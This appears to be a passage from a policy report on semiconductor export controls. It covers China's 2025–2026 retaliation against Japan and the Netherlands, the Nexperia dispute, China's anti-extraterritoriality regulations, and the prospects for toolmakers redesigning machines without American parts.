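The throttling began after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in November 2025 that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's military. MOFCOM gave Takaichi's remarks as the reason and did not mention chip controls. The ban also makes companies in other countries liable if they pass Chinese goods on to Japan for these purposes.

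The ban might cover about 40 per cent of China's exports to Japan, according to Bloomberg's *Xi Is Testing Japan's Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026). The next day China opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking. The ministry said the investigation followed a complaint from Chinese producers and that the price of the Japanese imports had fallen 31 per cent in two years, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *China announces another new trade measure against Japan as tensions rise*.

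The damage went well beyond defence companies. By June 2026 China had halted supplies of tungsten and of rare earths for magnets, hurting Japanese carmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Chinese trade data cited in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* suggest, however, that the stoppages mainly involved materials for the defence industry. In November, 12 Japanese experts, including a former deputy head of the national security secretariat, warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths among companies and industries if the curbs continued, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reports.

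Japan was also worried about yttrium, a rare earth that toolmakers use to protect the inside of etching machines. When the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Japan had asked the United States for help with a possible shortage, a Chinese spokesperson replied that the export controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons (quoted in Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026).

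These measures are good evidence that China can hurt Japan badly, but poor evidence that it would do so over chipmaking equipment. They may even weaken China's threat to retaliate over the equipment, because it can't threaten to withhold any mineral it is already withholding because of Taiwan. It could still offer to resume supplies if Japan relaxed its export controls on the equipment.

### Nexperia

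Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired it between 2018 and 2020. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025, BIS extended the list to majority-owned subsidiaries, which put Nexperia at risk of restrictions as well.

American officials had already told the Dutch government how Nexperia might avoid this. According to minutes of a June 2025 meeting, cited in a Dutch court document, the company would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. The American broadcaster KION published this account. The Americans reportedly also wanted more separation from Wingtech (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

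On 30 September the Dutch economics minister took powers over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had invoked since 1952. This was one day after it became clear that the company would face the same restrictions as Wingtech (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*). In separate proceedings brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under a trustee. On 4 October China banned certain exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of chips.

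The Dutch government denies that it was simply carrying out American policy. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Zhang of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign company. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) said Zhang had planned to ship machines out of Nexperia's German and British sites and move patents to China. Nexperia (2026) also says it went to court only to stop severe mismanagement.

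Both explanations are probably right. Zhang's conduct gave the Dutch a reason of their own to intervene, while the American rule helps explain why they did so that day. The Dutch government acknowledges that it was trying to secure an exemption from the rule. Nexperia is therefore a clear case of an ally suffering in a dispute that American export controls helped start, but those controls concerned company ownership and had nothing to do with ASML's machines.

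A trade deal between the United States and China did much to resolve the immediate shortage. On 30 October China announced that the United States had agreed to suspend the ownership rule for a year, according to a Caixin Global timeline (2025). In the same deal, China promised to allow exports of Nexperia's chips again. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November after talks with Chinese officials.

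In August 2026 a court in Dongguan, in southern China, froze about 2.1 billion yuan ($315 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its legal claims in China, with fines of up to €300 million if it disobeyed. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

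Nexperia's Chinese factories now operate separately from the rest of the group, and the company is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. The officials appointed by the Dutch court say that handing control back to Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, would endanger the business because of export controls in several countries. China's retaliation did not protect Wingtech, whose revenue fell 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

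### China's own rule for foreign goods

On 9 October 2025 China announced that it too would regulate goods made in other countries. The law firm Jones Day (2025) compares the new rule to the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules.

| | United States | China's October 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods containing the country's materials or parts | Over 25% of the value for most sales to China, zero for some machines with American chips | 0.1% or more of the value, for listed magnets, coating materials and components |
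| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | Covered by the foreign direct product rules | Covered if they are listed goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company | Covered, but suspended | Covered, but suspended |

Lithography machines use strong magnets to position the wafer precisely. Suppose a German company makes a positioning motor that sells for €100,000. If the magnets contain €100 worth of the listed Chinese rare earths, the company would need a Chinese licence to ship the motor to ASML in the Netherlands.

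In *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), MOFCOM said it would refuse most applications for military uses and for buyers on its control lists. It would decide case by case on goods for making processors at 14 nm or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the machines that produce either. China could therefore have slowed the supply of parts to ASML and Tokyo Electron, or demanded information about their customers, without banning anything outright.

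The main provisions were due to take effect on 1 December, but on 7 November China suspended them for a year, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reports. A year later China extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension of the ownership rule also runs out in January 2027, so each government can bring back its rule if the other does.

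This episode gives the allies a practical reason to worry about the foreign direct product rule, besides their legal objections. Every time the United States claims jurisdiction over a Dutch machine because of a chip inside it, China can more easily justify doing the same because of a magnet.

### A company that cannot obey both governments

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued regulations against what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. They extend earlier Chinese rules against foreign sanctions, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*.

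Chinese regulations, translated in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (2026), allow officials to identify foreign measures as improper. Officials consider whether a measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China. No organisation or individual may carry out a measure identified as improper, or help to do so. In the regulations, China also claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China.

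According to the law firm Reed Smith, Chinese officials can put a company on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze its Chinese assets, expel its staff and restrict its trade with China. They can extend these measures to companies it controls. A Chinese customer that suffers losses can also sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

Suppose the MATCH Act passes, the Netherlands refuses to match it, BIS forbids ASML to service machines at an advanced SMIC fab, and China then identifies the American rule as improper. If ASML stops sending engineers, SMIC can sue it in China, and Chinese officials can seize ASML's repair centre in Beijing. If ASML keeps sending them, BIS can fine it or restrict its supply of American lasers.

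The regulations let Chinese citizens and organisations apply for an exemption, but not foreign parent companies. ASML's Chinese subsidiary could therefore ask the State Council's legal officials for permission to follow the American rule. *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (Debevoise, 2026) warns multinational companies about such conflicts. The South China Morning Post quoted the European Chamber of Commerce in China complaining of the regulations' "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

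ASML would probably obey the United States. China was a larger market for ASML than the United States in 2025, but ASML needs American parts for machines that it sells everywhere. Punishing ASML would also hurt Chinese fabs, which depend on the company's machines and spare parts. A smaller supplier with a Chinese competitor would be much more vulnerable to Chinese retaliation.

A Dutch ban would put ASML in a better legal position than an American one, because ASML would be obeying its own government and China would find it harder to argue that the Netherlands had no proper connection to the company. China could still retaliate in other ways, as it did over Nexperia. But the regulations give the United States another reason to persuade allies instead of compelling their companies.

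China does not seem to have used the regulations against chip controls yet. Its first order blocking American sanctions, issued in May 2026 under older rules, concerned five companies accused of buying Iranian oil. According to Ma, China's commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law. People's Daily has since mentioned the regulations in an article about American pressure on ASML.

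### Removing American parts from a machine

A toolmaker might try to escape the conflict by redesigning its machines without American technology. The Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* lists this among the main weaknesses of the foreign direct product rule. How much a toolmaker would have to remove depends on which American rule covers the machine.

| Rule | What the toolmaker would have to remove | Difficulty |
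|---|---|---|
| Ordinary de minimis rule | Enough controlled American parts and software to bring their value down to 25% | Often low |
| Zero threshold for machines with American chips | Every American-made chip of a controlled type | Moderate |
| Machine made directly with American technology | The specified American designs, process instructions and software | High, since it may mean redesigning the machine |
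| Machine made with American-designed equipment | The equipment in the toolmaker's own factory that counts as a product of American technology | Moderate |
| Machine containing a chip made on American-designed equipment | Nearly every ordinary chip | Extremely high |

The Commerce Department found that ASML's EUV machine was already below the 25 per cent limit on American content, and ASML could replace Cymer's lasers in its DUV machines with Gigaphoton's. But the 2024 clause on contained chips would still cover ASML's machines because of the chips in their controllers and sensors. ASML can't redesign those parts alone, and the companies with the strongest reason to make chips without American equipment are Chinese.

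Most Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also have little reason to remove American parts now. BIS exempts their main shipments from home, so removing a part would rarely win them a sale that their own government allows. The MATCH Act would change this by threatening to end the exemptions. A toolmaker would then have to weigh its Chinese sales against the cost of a redesign and the risk that Congress would extend the rule again before the redesign was finished.

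There is little public evidence that large toolmakers have started removing American technology from their designs. ASML said in 2022 that its machines contained little of it, but that statement described existing machines, not a plan to change them. A company might replace American parts quietly, for example by choosing a Japanese valve over an American one whenever it updates a model. American parts makers would lose sales long before any machine was free of US jurisdiction.

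### Satellites without American parts

The satellite industry did remove American parts from some of its designs. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial communications satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A foreign satellite with even one controlled American component then needed American permission, which the United States would not give for a launch on a Chinese rocket. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space replaced the American components and advertised the result as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites between 2005 and 2012.

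The Economist reported in 2008 that American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market had fallen from an average of 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent. ITAR probably did not cause the whole drop, because demand for satellites also collapsed when the telecoms boom ended. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the more lenient EAR in 2014.

Even this simpler way of designing out American parts was hard to do properly. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for export violations. Some of its controlled parts had ended up in satellites sold as ITAR-free, and Thales Alenia Space then gave up the product line.

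Thales Alenia Space had to avoid American components, but it could use a European chip made on an Applied Materials machine, which a toolmaker facing the contained-chip clause can't do. The satellites also had the French government's consent, while a redesigned lithography machine would still need a Dutch or Japanese licence. The comparison suggests that toolmakers will find it much harder to design out American technology than satellite makers did. It also suggests that American suppliers can permanently lose customers if foreign companies come to see their parts as a legal risk.

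### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Chinese toolmakers could make the allies' cooperation less valuable by replacing all the foreign suppliers. The Chinese companies' share of world sales understates their progress, because they sell mostly at home. If China bought 40 per cent of the world's machines of each type, roughly the share of the big foreign toolmakers' sales that went to China in 2024, and Chinese companies sold nothing abroad, CSET's world shares would imply the following shares of the Chinese market.

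| Machine type | Chinese share of world sales | Implied Chinese share of sales in China |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | 28% |
| Physical vapour deposition | 10% | 25% |
| Deposition, all types | 7% | 18% |
| Lithography | Very small | About 1% (CSIS's estimate of needs met) |

These estimates are rough, since China buys more of some machines than others. But they imply that the allies have less power over etching than their world market share suggests. The United States and Japan hold 88 per cent of world sales, which gave a cost multiplier of 2.03 in the earlier calculation with σ at 4. The multiplier falls to about 1.5 if Chinese companies already supply 28 per cent of China's purchases, and would fall to 1.26 if they reached half.

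The calculation assumes that Chinese toolmakers could keep producing, but many still depend on foreign parts, which the MATCH Act would cut off.

China is still far behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team also has to turn the prototype into a machine that runs reliably day and night, which took ASML many years.

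### Did the controls speed this up?

China wanted its own chipmaking equipment long before October 2022. The government made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan, which it announced in 2015, so Chinese toolmakers would have made some of their gains anyway.

But government money can't easily get a toolmaker its first demanding customer. A new etcher improves when a fab runs thousands of wafers through it and tells the manufacturer what went wrong. A fab that can buy from Lam has little reason to risk its production on a local machine. After October 2022, YMTC had to take that risk for part of its production.

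Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose between 2020 and 2023, but those years include both the first American equipment controls and heavy Chinese subsidies, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

China has advanced much more in etching and deposition than in EUV, which it has been unable to buy since 2019. This is limited evidence that controls are not the main cause of Chinese progress, since otherwise China should have advanced most in EUV. The difficulty of the machine evidently matters more than the severity of the ban. Controls probably sped up Chinese toolmakers most in product lines where they already had a usable machine and mainly lacked customers.

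In November 2026 Fouquet joined ASML's finance chief in warning that the MATCH Act would probably speed up Chinese development. If they are right, China would have fewer machines for several years, but the United States would face more determined Chinese competitors. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how long Chinese lithography prototypes take to become useful.

### Compensation and joint defence

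The United States and its allies have offered each other some help against Chinese retaliation, but perhaps less than the threats call for. Leonard and colleagues report that during the 2024 talks on equipment controls, American officials worked with Japan on a plan to secure enough critical minerals. The G7 group of rich democracies has since pledged to reduce its reliance on any single country for rare earths by 2030. The benefits of Pax Silica membership include investment in mineral supplies.

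None of these amounts to a promise to compensate an ally that China punishes for restricting chipmaking equipment. In the earlier invented example, Chinese retaliation left the Netherlands one unit worse off if it adopted the controls than if it refused, even when Washington was certain to act. Compensation of more than one unit would make adopting the controls the better choice.

The allies also cannot be sure that the United States will keep its own controls in place. It suspended the ownership rule in a deal with China after the Dutch had intervened in Nexperia. Sjoerdsma complained in November 2026 that it "doesn't add up" for the United States to still let China buy some advanced AI chips while demanding stricter controls from its allies.

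The Dutch have meanwhile tried to reduce the risk by talking to China themselves. In a declaration on 25 November 2026, the day before Sjoerdsma's remarks, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers reaffirmed their dialogue on export controls and promised close communication about semiconductors. The Dutch have reason to do so because the G7's pledge runs to 2030, while the MATCH Act could require the Netherlands to stop selling immersion DUV machines to China in 2027.
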